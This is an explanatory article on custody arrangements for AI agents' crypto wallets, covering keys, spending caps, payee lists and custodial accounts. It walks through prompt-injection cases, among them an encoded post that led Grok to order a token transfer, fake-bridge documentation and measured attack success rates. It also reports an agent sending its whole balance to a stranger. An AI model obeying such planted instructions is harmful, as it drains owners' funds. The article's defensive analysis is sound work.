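# Custody models for AI agent wallets: where keys live, where limits are enforced and who must be trusted

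## Keys, signatures and spending limits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary code carries it out. Some agents can buy data, settle invoices or trade tokens with money that belongs to a person or firm, called the owner. Every cryptocurrency payment needs a digital signature, which is made with a secret number called the private key. A custody model is an arrangement for holding that key and controlling its use. It determines where the key is kept, what stops the agent from overspending, and whose honesty, code or hardware the owner relies on.

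*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines the field by the power to move money, not by how sophisticated the software is. A simple script with authority over a wallet can qualify, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations does not. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new payment protocols for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. One example is USDC, which the company Circle issues and redeems at one US dollar.

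A wallet holding 1,000 USDC is enough to compare all the custody models. Its owner lets the agent spend up to 50 USDC a day in total, and only with three payees: a data supplier, a hosting company and a translator.

### From a secret number to a final payment

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. The *User guide* for MetaMask, a popular wallet app, compares Ethereum's ledger to a spreadsheet with a row for each account and a column for each asset. To make a payment, the payer sends a request to lower one number and raise another, rather than sending the asset itself across the network.

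On Ethereum a private key is a random number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. An elliptic-curve calculation turns it into a public key, and nobody has a practical way to reverse the calculation. The account's address, which identifies it publicly, is the last 20 bytes of a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the public key. The ethereum.org page *Ethereum accounts* says "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys", because the funds stay on the ledger and the key is used to move them.

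Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls a private key a bearer asset and contrasts it with an API key. A web service can limit an API key to a few functions, but a private key covers everything the account can do, and nobody can cancel a stolen copy. The owner's only remedy is to move the money to a new account before the thief takes it.

A signature is a number computed from the private key and one particular message. Anyone can check it against the address without learning the key, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that someone able to use the key approved that exact message, but not that the owner wanted the payment. Much of the trouble with agents comes from this difference.

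A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. According to ethereum.org's page *Transactions*, its fields include a recipient, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency, which also pays the fees), a data field, and a counter called the nonce, which stops anyone from submitting the same signed payment twice. USDC is a program on the chain with its own table of balances, so a USDC payment is a transaction sent to that program. The data field contains a code for the program's "transfer" function, the payee's address and the amount. For a payment of 20 USDC the amount is 20,000,000, because USDC is counted in millionths. The raw transaction is a string of hexadecimal digits, and approving it without decoding it is called "blind signing". Software that enforces a spending limit also has to decode the string, because the ether field is zero in a USDC payment.

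The USDC program is a smart contract, which consists of code and data stored at an address on the chain. The code runs as written whenever a transaction calls it. *Introduction to smart contracts*, also on ethereum.org, uses Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, which dispenses a snack for the right money without a shop employee. A contract has no private key. Its code determines what happens to its balance, so a contract can hold the 1,000 USDC and release no more than 50 a day.

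Deployed code cannot change, but developers can have a contract pass its work to another contract that they can replace. Circle built the USDC contract to be pausable and upgradeable, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*. Anyone who can upgrade a contract can change or remove its spending rules, so those rules depend on how well upgrade access is controlled.

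A signed transaction waits briefly in a public pool until a validator, one of the computers that write the ledger, includes it in a block. The sender can still cancel it during that wait. MetaMask tells its users that once the network has confirmed a payment, neither the company nor anyone else can revert it, and the only remedy is to ask the recipient to send the money back. The block later becomes "finalized", and *Transactions* estimates that changing it would then take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars. A bank or card company can undo a fraudulent payment, but Allen and colleagues point out that a decentralised system has no operator who can do so, and they argue for guardrails, such as spending caps, that apply before the harm occurs.

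USDC has an issuer, Circle, but according to its *Legal & Privacy* page, Circle cannot reverse or recall a transaction once someone has initiated it. Circle can block an address, which prevents the tokens there from moving. According to CryptoSlate, it can do so only if it judges that the network's security or integrity is under threat, or if it receives a valid legal order from a recognised US or French authority. Blocking a thief's address stops the thief from spending the tokens but does not refund the owner.

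### One payment, and five places to check it

Suppose the translator emails an invoice for 20 USDC.

The model reads the email along with its standing instructions (the prompt), which may include a limit such as "spend no more than 50 USDC a day, and only with these three payees". It then outputs a request for the surrounding program to pay 20 USDC to a given address. The prompt is the earliest point at which a limit can be set, and only the model's own processing of the text enforces a limit set there.

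Next, the agent's program receives the request and builds the transaction. Here a developer can compare the amount and the address with fixed values, and no wording in an email can change the result. The agent can bypass this check if it can call the signing functions directly. *AESP* (2026), a protocol design for agent payments, therefore makes its guarantee conditional on all signing passing through the policy code, which enforces the owner's rules on amounts, payees and so on. For browsers, the design puts the policy code, the budget counter and the signing code together in a separate worker whose memory the agent's own thread cannot reach. The counter needs as much protection as the rules, because if the limit is 50 a day, anyone who can reset the counter to zero can spend another 50.

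In many set-ups, a signing service keeps the key off the agent's machine. The agent sends the service an unsigned transaction and a credential that identifies the agent. The service checks the request against the policy, using software called a policy engine, and then signs or refuses. A thief with the credential can request signatures, but only under the same rules as the agent.

Algithami recommends this separation and would never leave a long-lived private key in an agent's memory or files. Early in 2026, an attacker used a malicious email to extract private keys from the agent framework OpenClaw in under five minutes. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) starts from this incident and warns that locking the key away moves the attack from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key."

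A wallet can also require co-signers, who each hold either part of a key or a whole key and can run a check before signing. A co-signer that approves every request adds no scrutiny, and a check is more useful when it draws on information that the agent's program did not supply.

The last place a limit can be enforced is on the chain. If a smart contract holds the money, it can check the payment against the limit while executing it. Every computer that verifies the ledger runs the same code, so neither the agent nor the firm hosting it can skip the check. Algithami, whose examples include a cap of 100 USDC a day, considers this a qualitatively stronger guarantee than "the agent should behave" because it holds even after an attacker has taken over the agent's machine. However, the contract works only with data on the chain. It can match an address and add up amounts, but it cannot verify whether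 the translator delivered the work.

The chain can also enforce limits at the moment a transaction runs, whereas a check before signing can only use the ledger's earlier state. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested 50 scripted attacks that exploited this delay, for example by replacing an exchange contract's code after the check had passed. A guard that simulated each transaction before signing missed all 50. An allowlist, which restricts the agent to a fixed set of addresses and contracts, missed 40. Ghosh's own guard attached conditions to each transaction, the wallet's contract enforced them at execution, and no attacker gained anything. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so these rates don't predict how the guards would perform in practice. The weakness is real, though, and it matters far more for trades than for a plain payment of 20 USDC, where an attacker can change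 little between check and execution.

### What "custody" runs together

In everyday use, whoever holds the key has custody. For an agent's wallet, custody involves three questions that can have different answers: where the key is kept, where spending limits are enforced, and who must be trusted.

Where a key is stored does not determine who can use it. An agent with a credential can obtain signatures from a key it never holds, and a bad signature affects the owner's balance in the same way whether or not the agent holds the key.

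Wallets differ in who enforces the spending policy: the agent's own program, the provider (the company or network that runs the wallet service), a co-signer or the chain. Without enforcement, even a well-guarded key can be used to sign a transfer of 1,000 USDC as easily as one of 20. Ghosh lists what the owner must trust even in a design with formal proofs: the guard's code and its control of the key, the wallet contract, accurate balance reports from the tokens, accurate prices, and a policy that matches what the owner wants. The proofs no longer hold if the agent has the key and can call the wallet's unguarded function.

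Wallet marketing pages tend not to say who can change the policy, but a bad answer to this question can undo good answers to the other two. A contract may enforce a limit of 50 USDC a day perfectly, but if the agent's credential can also call the function that sets the limit, the real limit is 1,000. The power to change the rules can't be removed, because owners need it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, notes that loose limits let large unauthorised payments through and tight ones block legitimate work. Most owners will get the number wrong at first and want to adjust it, so the practical question is whose approval a change requires.

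Letting one party hold all three powers is convenient, but a single break-in can then compromise all three. Algithami ranks this kind of correlated failure as the most dangerous, where the agent, the policy engine and the signer are compromised together because they share credentials or a hosting environment. The survey also lists insiders at custody providers as potential attackers, since they can use their access to bypass controls that outsiders cannot.

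### Five models and five tests

Five arrangements are in use, and real products mix them. In a custodial account, a provider holds the keys and owes the owner a balance, much as a bank does. In the secure-hardware model, the key stays inside an isolated computing environment meant to keep it even from the people who run the machine. With a split key, several parties hold shares of the key and jointly produce one ordinary signature. With a smart-contract account, the spending rules run as code on the blockchain, and the owner can sign a limited permission for the agent's own key. With a multisig, funds move only after a set number of separate keys have signed, commonly three out of five.

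Each model faces the same five events, all applied to the wallet with 1,000 USDC, a limit of 50 a day and three payees:

1. The agent is misled into paying a stranger. Something it reads persuades it to send money to a fourth address.
2. An attacker copies the agent's machine in full, with its files, memory, credentials and any key or key share on it.
3. The provider turns out to be dishonest, or an intruder controls its systems.
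4. Someone tries to raise the limit or add a payee. It could be the agent, a thief with the agent's credential or an employee of the provider.
5. The provider goes offline, and the owner wants the 1,000 USDC back.

How much can be lost matters as much as whether a loss is possible. If an attacker copies a bare private key, they can take all 1,000 USDC in one transaction. If only the daily cap holds, a misled agent loses at most 50 USDC a day, so the owner has 20 days to notice before the wallet is empty. If the payee list holds as well, the stranger gets nothing, but the agent can still overpay the translator or pay an invoice for work that nobody did, up to 50 USDC a day.

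### Why a limit in the prompt fails the first test

Prompt injection means planting text in what an agent reads so that it will follow an attacker's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the problem to how language models work. Unlike a database, which can keep commands and data apart, a model receives the owner's sentence about 50 USDC and the attacker's sentence about an urgent new bank address as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, the centre's technical director for platforms research wrote that "there is only ever 'next token'". The post warned that the attack may never be fully mitigated and, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), advised focusing on limiting the damage.

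Models have become much harder to fool since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time when typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of the time when hidden in content that an agent processes. An agent that handles invoices is exposed to these hidden instructions. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker could easily send the eighteen emails needed for roughly even odds of succeeding at least once.

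These tests also may not cover the attacks best suited to wallets. Ghosh ran 20 episodes in which Claude models operated a wallet, with planted instructions in six of the ten tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one with the clean browser score, and the smaller Claude Haiku both ignored a spoofed invoice and a fake exchange. But both proposed depositing funds into a fake bridge, a supposed service for moving funds between chains, that they found in doctored documentation. Their task called for a bridge, and the documentation named one without any text that looked like an override.

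OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same shift towards social engineering, in which attackers deceive their targets with plausible requests. One email attack on ChatGPT in 2025 worked half the time in testing. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who is allowed to grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds.

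Signatures give no protection when an agent is deceived before anything is signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) documents attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed payment mandates. Instructions hidden in product descriptions influenced which product the agent ranked first, and the resulting mandates were cryptographically valid but reflected the manipulated ranking.

A spending limit in the prompt depends on the same model that the attacker has misled. Adding a second model as a reviewer helps only partly. In Ghosh's scripted tests, a reviewer built on Claude Opus 5.5 stopped three of five invoices redirected to an attacker, three of five payments to a look-alike address and none of five fake-bridge deposits. A plain allowlist stopped all fifteen. Five cases of each kind is a small sample, but the allowlist's result did not depend on how convincing the attacker was,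 because the attacker's address was not on the list.

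## Two agents that lost funds without a stolen key

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give its program the private key. A developer stores the key in a file or a setting on the agent's machine, and the program signs whatever transactions it builds. No provider, co-signer or contract checks a payment before it reaches the ledger.

For the wallet with 1,000 USDC, an agent-held key fails three of the five tests. A misled agent can send a stranger the whole balance. An attacker who copies the machine gets the key itself. The limit of 50 a day exists only in the program or the prompt, so anyone who can edit them can remove it. The key passes the other two tests because no provider is involved that could turn dishonest or go offline. An owner with a backup of the key can always move the money, but gives up some of that independence under the more elaborate models.

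Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase launched, warns developers about an even looser version, in which the agent generates its own key through prompting. This puts the key in the agent's conversation, where logs, caches and intermediary software can leak it. Base recommends a separate signing service instead, and Coinbase's developer wallets provide one that uses secure hardware. Keeping the key away from the agent makes the key much harder to steal, but in 2026 two agents lost six-figure sums without anyone stealing a key.

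### A 300-dollar gift of 52 million tokens

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent was supposed to turn this into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash published as pashpashpash, describes an agent with almost complete freedom. It ran on OpenClaw, traded through exchange protocols and could send tokens to anyone without asking. Pash does not say where the private key was, but the agent had full use of it. Pash mentions no spending cap or payee list, and no such limit stopped the transfer that followed.

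Soon after the agent appeared on X, strangers launched a token in its name, LOBSTAR. They directed the trading fees to its wallet and gave the agent five percent of the supply. When people begged it for money, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a remark about it.

Then its session crashed. The name of one tool call exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every later request because the faulty message was still in the history. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but a crash does not trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session. It had the agent's personality and notes, which were stored as files, but no record that the wallet already held tens of millions of LOBSTAR, because the agent had never written that down.

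Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It relearned its routine from them, but not its wallet balance. A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It assumed that everything in the wallet was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports a transfer of about 52.4 million tokens, worth 441,788 dollars. That is nearly 1,500 times the intended gift. It also says observers suspected a decimal error. Pash's explanation fits the amount better, because the agent sent its whole balance and a misplaced decimal point would produce that amount only by coincidence.

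The recipient sold part of the tokens for about 40,000 dollars. Pash reports a loss of roughly 450,000 dollars, but that figure is the market price multiplied by the number of tokens, and anyone selling five percent of a new token's supply at once would probably get much less. The wallet recovered in a way few owners could count on. Publicity from the blunder drove trading in LOBSTAR, and by the end of the day the wallet held more than 300,000 dollars, well above its original funding.

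### Grok's wallet and the bot that took its orders

Bankrbot is an account on X that carries out cryptocurrency orders written as ordinary posts. Bankr, the company behind it, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, a user asked Grok in March 2025 to name a token and launched its suggestion, DRB, through Bankr. Trading fees began to accumulate in Grok's wallet. Later that day a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ether of these fees, and Bankr responded by ignoring Grok's posts. Within a week the wallet had collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

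Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out the block. In May 2026 an attacker posted an encoded message on X. Grok decoded it and posted the result, a plain order for Bankrbot to transfer tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid command and sent three billion DRB to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, while CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000.

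Grok's wallet also held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly expanded the range of transfers it could make. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker had sent this token as a gift. Anyone can send a token to an address without the owner's consent, so if this is right, an outsider could expand the agent's authority without changing any settings.

Published descriptions conflict on who held the key. Bankr's team said after the loss that the company "doesn't custody it or hold keys" and that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. According to Base's developer guide, Bankr stores and manages the keys, but another Base page calls the Bankr wallet "self-custodied". *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), published by Bankr's wallet supplier, Privy, describes wallets that run on a server, are tied to the user's X account, and let Bankrbot execute transactions for the user.

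Privy's documentation for user wallets says the company splits each key and reassembles it only inside a secure enclave, to sign a transaction with the user's explicit authorization. If Grok's wallet worked the same way, Bankr could truthfully deny holding the key and still obtain a signature for the transfer. A public reply from the chatbot counted as the user's authorization.

Few limits were in place to stop the attack. Bankr's developer guide, *Safety & Access Control*, described read-only access and IP address restrictions, and advised keeping little money in an agent's wallet. It listed no spending cap, and transactions submitted through Bankr's API ran without a confirmation prompt. The access controls applied to API keys, but the attacker's order arrived as a post on X. Bankr has a switch that disables orders from X replies. CryptoSlate says the switch was already available at the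 time, while BeInCrypto describes it as a response to the loss. Even if it was available, it might not have helped, because Bankr's founder said the wallet had no administrator at xAI who could have used it.

The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. About 80% of the funds later came back, and the remaining 20% stayed in dispute. A group called the DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

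### What a cap, a payee list and a second signer would have changed

Lobstar Wilde sent the wrong amount, and Grok's wallet paid the wrong recipient. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that a bank can often reverse both kinds of error.

A daily cap would have prevented nearly all of both losses. Bankr later introduced default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, according to its *Protecting Your Account*. Under these limits, Lobstar Wilde could have made its $300 gift, but not the transfer it actually sent. An attacker who kept control of Grok would have needed about 300 days to extract $150,000.

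The cap has to count every asset, though. Both agents sent obscure tokens, so a limit on SOL, ether and USDC alone would have let both transfers through. Bankr values each transaction at submission using quotes from on-chain markets, and refuses it if no quote is available. This is a sensible default, but a quote for a thinly traded token can be badly wrong or manipulated by an attacker. A cap on USDC payments is more dependable because USDC's value hardly moves.

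A payee allowlist would have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, provided that the attacker could not add an address to it. Bankr now offers such a list, with a default 24-hour wait for each new entry, but the owner has to turn the list on. A list would not have worked for Lobstar Wilde, because the agent's purpose was to give money to strangers. An owner who can't name the payees in advance has to rely on the cap.

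The USDC wallet needs both a daily cap and a list of approved payees. If its agent restarted, mistook the balance for the day's budget and tried to pay the translator 1,000 USDC, only the cap would stop the payment, because the translator is an approved payee. Without the list, the agent could still send a stranger up to 50 USDC a day.

Experiments support the use of recipient lists, though they also show false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agent providers lock up a deposit and forfeit part of it when an agent breaks a stated rule. The paper tests its rules, mainly lists of permitted recipients, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks in banking, email and similar settings. The rules flagged 399 of 427 successful attacks, but also 16 of 194 runs without a violation. In one false alarm,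 a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife, whose address was in the request but not on the list. At least one rule targeted a specific phishing link from the benchmark, so the detection rate would probably be lower elsewhere.

Hua and colleagues also examined both 2026 losses. They note that checking the recipient and amount works for honest errors as well as manipulation. Their insurance would have suited Bankr better than Pash. Bankr could have put up a deposit for its users, but Pash both ran the agent and owned the money, so Pash would have had to fund any payout.

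A second signer might not have prevented the loss of tokens from Grok's wallet. Two programs were already involved, and Bankrbot treated Grok's output as sufficient authorization. If Bankr had also held a second key, it would presumably have approved the order its bot had just accepted. A person at xAI might well have refused, but nobody there was looking after the wallet.

Pash would surely have questioned a transfer of more than 400,000 dollars to a stranger. But approving every 300-dollar gift would have been tedious, and people who approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them. Letting the agent sign alone up to 500 dollars and requiring Pash's signature for anything larger would avoid most of this work.

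### Key theft and misuse of authority

Someone who steals a private key can sign transactions on any machine, bypassing the wallet service and its rules. Keeping the key out of reach prevents this, but it doesn't help when an agent is misled or makes a mistake. In those cases the payment uses a permission the owner granted and carries a valid signature, so only a limit on that permission can stop it.

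An owner needs both protections. A thief who has the agent's key and can sign elsewhere can bypass a cap enforced by a signing service, but a cap in a smart contract still applies unless that key can also change the rules.

Stealing a credential is closer to misuse than to key theft. For example, a thief with an agent's Bankr API key cannot raise the wallet's limits, because changing them requires a web login. But according to Privy, users sign in to Bankr's site with their X credentials, so someone who took over the X account might be able to raise the limits as well as spend within them. Bankr advises owners who suspect a theft to pause the wallet before revoking the API key, because revocation does not stop transactions that have already passed the access check.

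Better models attempt fewer transactions that a limit has to block. In Ghosh's live trials with Claude models, the agents did not follow most of the planted instructions, although they knew they were on a test chain and may have been more careful than usual. Haiku reported trying to follow two of them, a fake airdrop and a request to transfer ownership, and a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the calls. But resistance to planted instructions would not have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens. The stranger had asked for only 4 SOL, and the agent sent 52 million tokens because of its own mistake.

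## Custodial accounts: Coinbase for Agents

With a custodial account, neither the agent nor the owner has a private key. An exchange such as Coinbase pools customers' tokens at blockchain addresses it controls, and records in an internal ledger how much it owes each customer. The owner's 1,000 USDC is an entry in that ledger. If the owner swaps 50 USDC for ether on the exchange, Coinbase lowers one entry and raises another, and nothing happens on the blockchain. Coinbase signs a transaction only when it moves tokens between addresses, for example to pay out a withdrawal.

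On 11 June 2026 Coinbase opened these accounts to AI agents through Coinbase for Agents. The product, which is separate from Coinbase's developer wallets, connects an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to a customer's existing account, where the assistant can trade and buy data. The agent works inside a compartment of the owner's account, and the owner remains the customer, although an early version of Coinbase's documentation said the agent gets "its own financial account".

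### Access without a key

Most agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. The owner signs in on Coinbase's website, approves a set of permissions and chooses which parts of the account to share. The agent's app then receives a token that it attaches to each request. Coding agents can instead use a command-line program with an API key, which the owner downloads as a file and can restrict to certain IP addresses. Neither the token nor the API key can sign a blockchain transaction.

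The main protection at launch was the isolated portfolio, a separate portfolio with its own balance. Coinbase advises owners to create one before connecting an agent, and to put in only what they are willing to risk. An owner who moves 1,000 USDC into a new portfolio and shares only that portfolio keeps the agent from trading with the rest of the account. Coinbase's software enforces this separation with a permission check. According to the changelog for Coinbase's trading interface, the company has enforced per-portfolio access for this kind of sign-in since May 2025.

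Owners can easily miss this protection. In its setup guide for agents, Coinbase tells them to explain dedicated portfolios only if the user asks about portfolios or limiting access, and adds "Don't bring this up otherwise." Owners still choose which portfolios to share when they reach the approval screen, but those who set up the connection by chatting with the agent may not know that they can use a separate one. Isolated portfolios also support only spot crypto trading, so an owner who wants the agent to trade US futures has to give it access to the default portfolio.

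### What Coinbase promised in June and what exists now

Coinbase's launch post said the company had "built limits and control from day 1", but promised that exact spending rules would come "soon". Press reports disagreed on whether users could already set spending limits. The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay* described users setting them as they connected, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that rules on trade size and spending were still to come. The caps arrived about five months after launch. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported new controls on 11 November, and *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading* (Bulusu, 2026) described them as trading limits and product permissions.

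| Control | At launch, June 2026 | After the November update |
|---|---|---|
| Separate portfolio | Available | Available, for spot crypto only |
| Maximum per order | Promised | Available, but the owner must set it |
| Maximum per 24 hours | Promised, as a limit on spending | Available, but the owner must set it |
| Withdrawals | Limits described as a coming feature | No tool allows them |
| Buying data | Due the following week | Up to 5 USDC per payment |
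| Owner's own payee list | Not offered | Not offered |

In The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026), Lincoln Murr, Coinbase's head of AI product, described telling an agent to rebalance a portfolio every week, read the news and "throw $10" into anything interesting. Exact spending rules were still to come, so the $10 was presumably only an instruction to the model, and the actual limit was the money in the portfolio.

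An owner who connects an agent today without setting limits is in much the same position, because Coinbase then applies no cap to orders.

### A 50 USDC order and a refused 500 USDC order

Coinbase gives agents no tool for sending money out of the account, except to buy data. These purchases use x402, a payment standard that Coinbase developed, in which a web service answers a request with a price and releases the data once the client has paid. The agent can buy only from a catalogue that Coinbase curates, which includes the search service Exa and the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, and can pay at most 5 USDC at a time. The data supplier among the three payees might be in the catalogue, but the agent cannot pay the translator or the hosting company from this account.

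Suppose the owner sets the new per-order and 24-hour caps to 50 dollars each, and the agent wants to buy ether with 50 USDC.

1. The agent calls Coinbase's order tool, naming the market, the portfolio and the amount to spend. Its app attaches the credential.
2. Coinbase checks that the credential is valid, that the owner approved this kind of action, and that the portfolio is one the agent may use.
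3. Coinbase estimates the order's value in dollars, without fees, and compares it with both limits. It adds up the orders of the last 24 hours for the second comparison.
4. The order is within both limits, so Coinbase sends it to the exchange. When the order fills, the portfolio's USDC balance falls and its ether balance rises.

If the agent asks for 500 USDC of ether instead, the request passes the second step and fails at the third. Coinbase places no order and returns an error with the remaining limit. Splitting the purchase into ten orders of 50 gets around the per-order limit but not the 24-hour one. Because the window rolls, the agent also can't spend 50 just before midnight and another 50 just after.

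Whether a person reviews an order before it is placed depends on the connection. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) reports that the official ChatGPT plugin requires the customer to approve each order, while a separate connection allows automated trading without that step. Some assistants ask for confirmation without being required to. In Coinbase's tests, Claude previewed orders and asked for confirmation in the chat, ChatGPT placed them in a single turn, and Claude's desktop app refused most orders that the web version accepted. These behaviors are not a reliable control, because a new model or a planted instruction could change them.

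### A rule in the company's software

The spending cap runs on Coinbase's servers, where neither the agent nor anyone controlling the agent's machine can edit it. Coinbase can check orders against the cap well because it sees every order, keeps the running total and knows the market price. If a limit applies to an order that Coinbase cannot value, it refuses the order, the same cautious default that Bankr chose.

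Coinbase alone still writes and interprets the caps, and it can change them. It exempts from them closing a position, the automatic exits attached to an order, conversions, and transfers between the owner's own portfolios. Some of these exemptions make sense, since a cap that stopped an agent from closing a losing position could make the loss worse. But if the agent can reach two portfolios, the transfer exemption could let it move the owner's savings into the one it trades from. The price estimate is another weak point, because a market order can fill for more than Coinbase estimated. The owner gets an exact ceiling on a purchase only if the agent specifies the amount to spend.

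For data purchases, the agent can set a lower maximum for each request, but the owner has no documented way to set a daily total. According to the guide, a budget in the prompt "is not a server-enforced session spending limit". At 5 USDC each, ten purchases would use up the daily budget and 200 would spend the whole 1,000, unless one of Coinbase's "additional account and spending controls" stopped them first. The agent could also waste money by retrying a timed-out payment under a new reference number, because Coinbase may then set aside funds a second time.

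The portfolio boundary may not limit this spending either. According to Coinbase, data payments come from the owner's retail USDC balance, with no separate wallet to fund. An owner who puts 1,000 USDC in an isolated portfolio therefore can't assume that the agent's data spending is capped at that amount.

A customer cannot inspect the code that makes these decisions. If Coinbase miscounted orders or applied an exemption too broadly, the customer would probably learn of it from the account statement. Anyone can read a limit in a smart contract and check how it was applied to each payment. However, Coinbase can fix a mistake for every customer at once, without asking anyone to move money to a new contract.

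### What the owner relies on Coinbase for

The custodian's own security comes first, because an intruder who reaches its wallets doesn't need to touch any customer's agent, and limits on customers' orders don't prevent the theft. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion of cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the company traced the theft to a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools, which together helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices.

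The aftermath shows that a custodian can both block customers' access to their funds and cover their losses. Binance froze withdrawals for more than two days, and customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion once it reopened, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026). But The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026) reports that the company had by then replaced about 95% of the stolen tokens with its own money, including its emergency reserve. Binance plans to rebuild that reserve to about $1 billion, which would cover less than a sixth of such a loss. The company's wealth was its customers' main protection, and a smaller exchange might have failed.

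Insiders are a risk even when the wallets are secure. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' personal data, then used it to impersonate the company. They obtained no passwords or private keys, and Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending them money.

If a custodian becomes insolvent, the owner has a legal claim, whereas with other wallets the owner would still have a key. US deposit insurance does not cover crypto. Coinbase warned in a quarterly report in May 2022 that a bankruptcy court might treat its customers as general unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left after other creditors are paid. It has since worded its user agreement to keep customers' crypto out of its creditors' reach. Such wording can decide the outcome. In January 2023 a New York bankruptcy judge ruled that about $4.2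 billion in interest-paying accounts at Celsius, a failed crypto lender, belonged to the company because its terms of use had transferred ownership of the deposits.

Coinbase's terms also make the owner responsible for the agent's mistakes. The disclaimer in its guide says the company does not guarantee the accuracy of anything an agent does, and makes the user "solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing any trades". This suits the ChatGPT plugin, where the customer approves each order, but it suits automated trading poorly, because the product can execute orders without the owner's review. If Lobstar Wilde had made its mistake through Coinbase, Pash would have had little basis for a claim. A dispute over an order that exceeded the owner's cap because Coinbase's own check had failed would be different, since it would not be about the agent's accuracy.

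### What a custodian can do that a key cannot

For many owners these risks are worth taking. A Coinbase customer who loses a password can regain access by proving their identity, while someone who loses the only copy of a private key loses the money. A custodian can also lock an account while the owner investigates. To cut off a single agent, the owner revokes its connection in the account's security settings. Deleting the chat or the agent's local files does not revoke the connection.

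Coinbase also monitors agents' payments the same way it monitors its other business, including with "know your transaction" checks, which screen payments for links to crime or sanctions. This screening protects the financial system more than the owner. A wasteful purchase from a legitimate data provider would pass, because the software doesn't check whether a purchase is what the owner wanted.

The custodian's control over trading is more useful against theft. In March 2018, attackers used stolen Binance API keys to spend the victims' bitcoin on an obscure token, Viacoin, which they sold at inflated prices from accounts they controlled. This moved money out of the victims' accounts without a withdrawal. Binance's automatic checks blocked withdrawals from the attackers' accounts, and the company reversed the trades, which would have been final on a blockchain.

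The drawback of these powers is that the custodian can use them even when the owner objects. A fraud alert can lock out an honest customer, and a court can order Coinbase to freeze an account. The agent's work then stops until the company or the court is satisfied.

### The legal line between hosted and unhosted wallets

US anti-money-laundering rules distinguish wallets by who controls the money. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, set out the distinction in guidance in May 2019. The provider of a hosted wallet receives, stores and sends cryptocurrency for its customers. FinCEN treats the provider as a money transmitter, which must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious activity. The owner of an unhosted wallet deals directly with the blockchain and has sole control of the funds.

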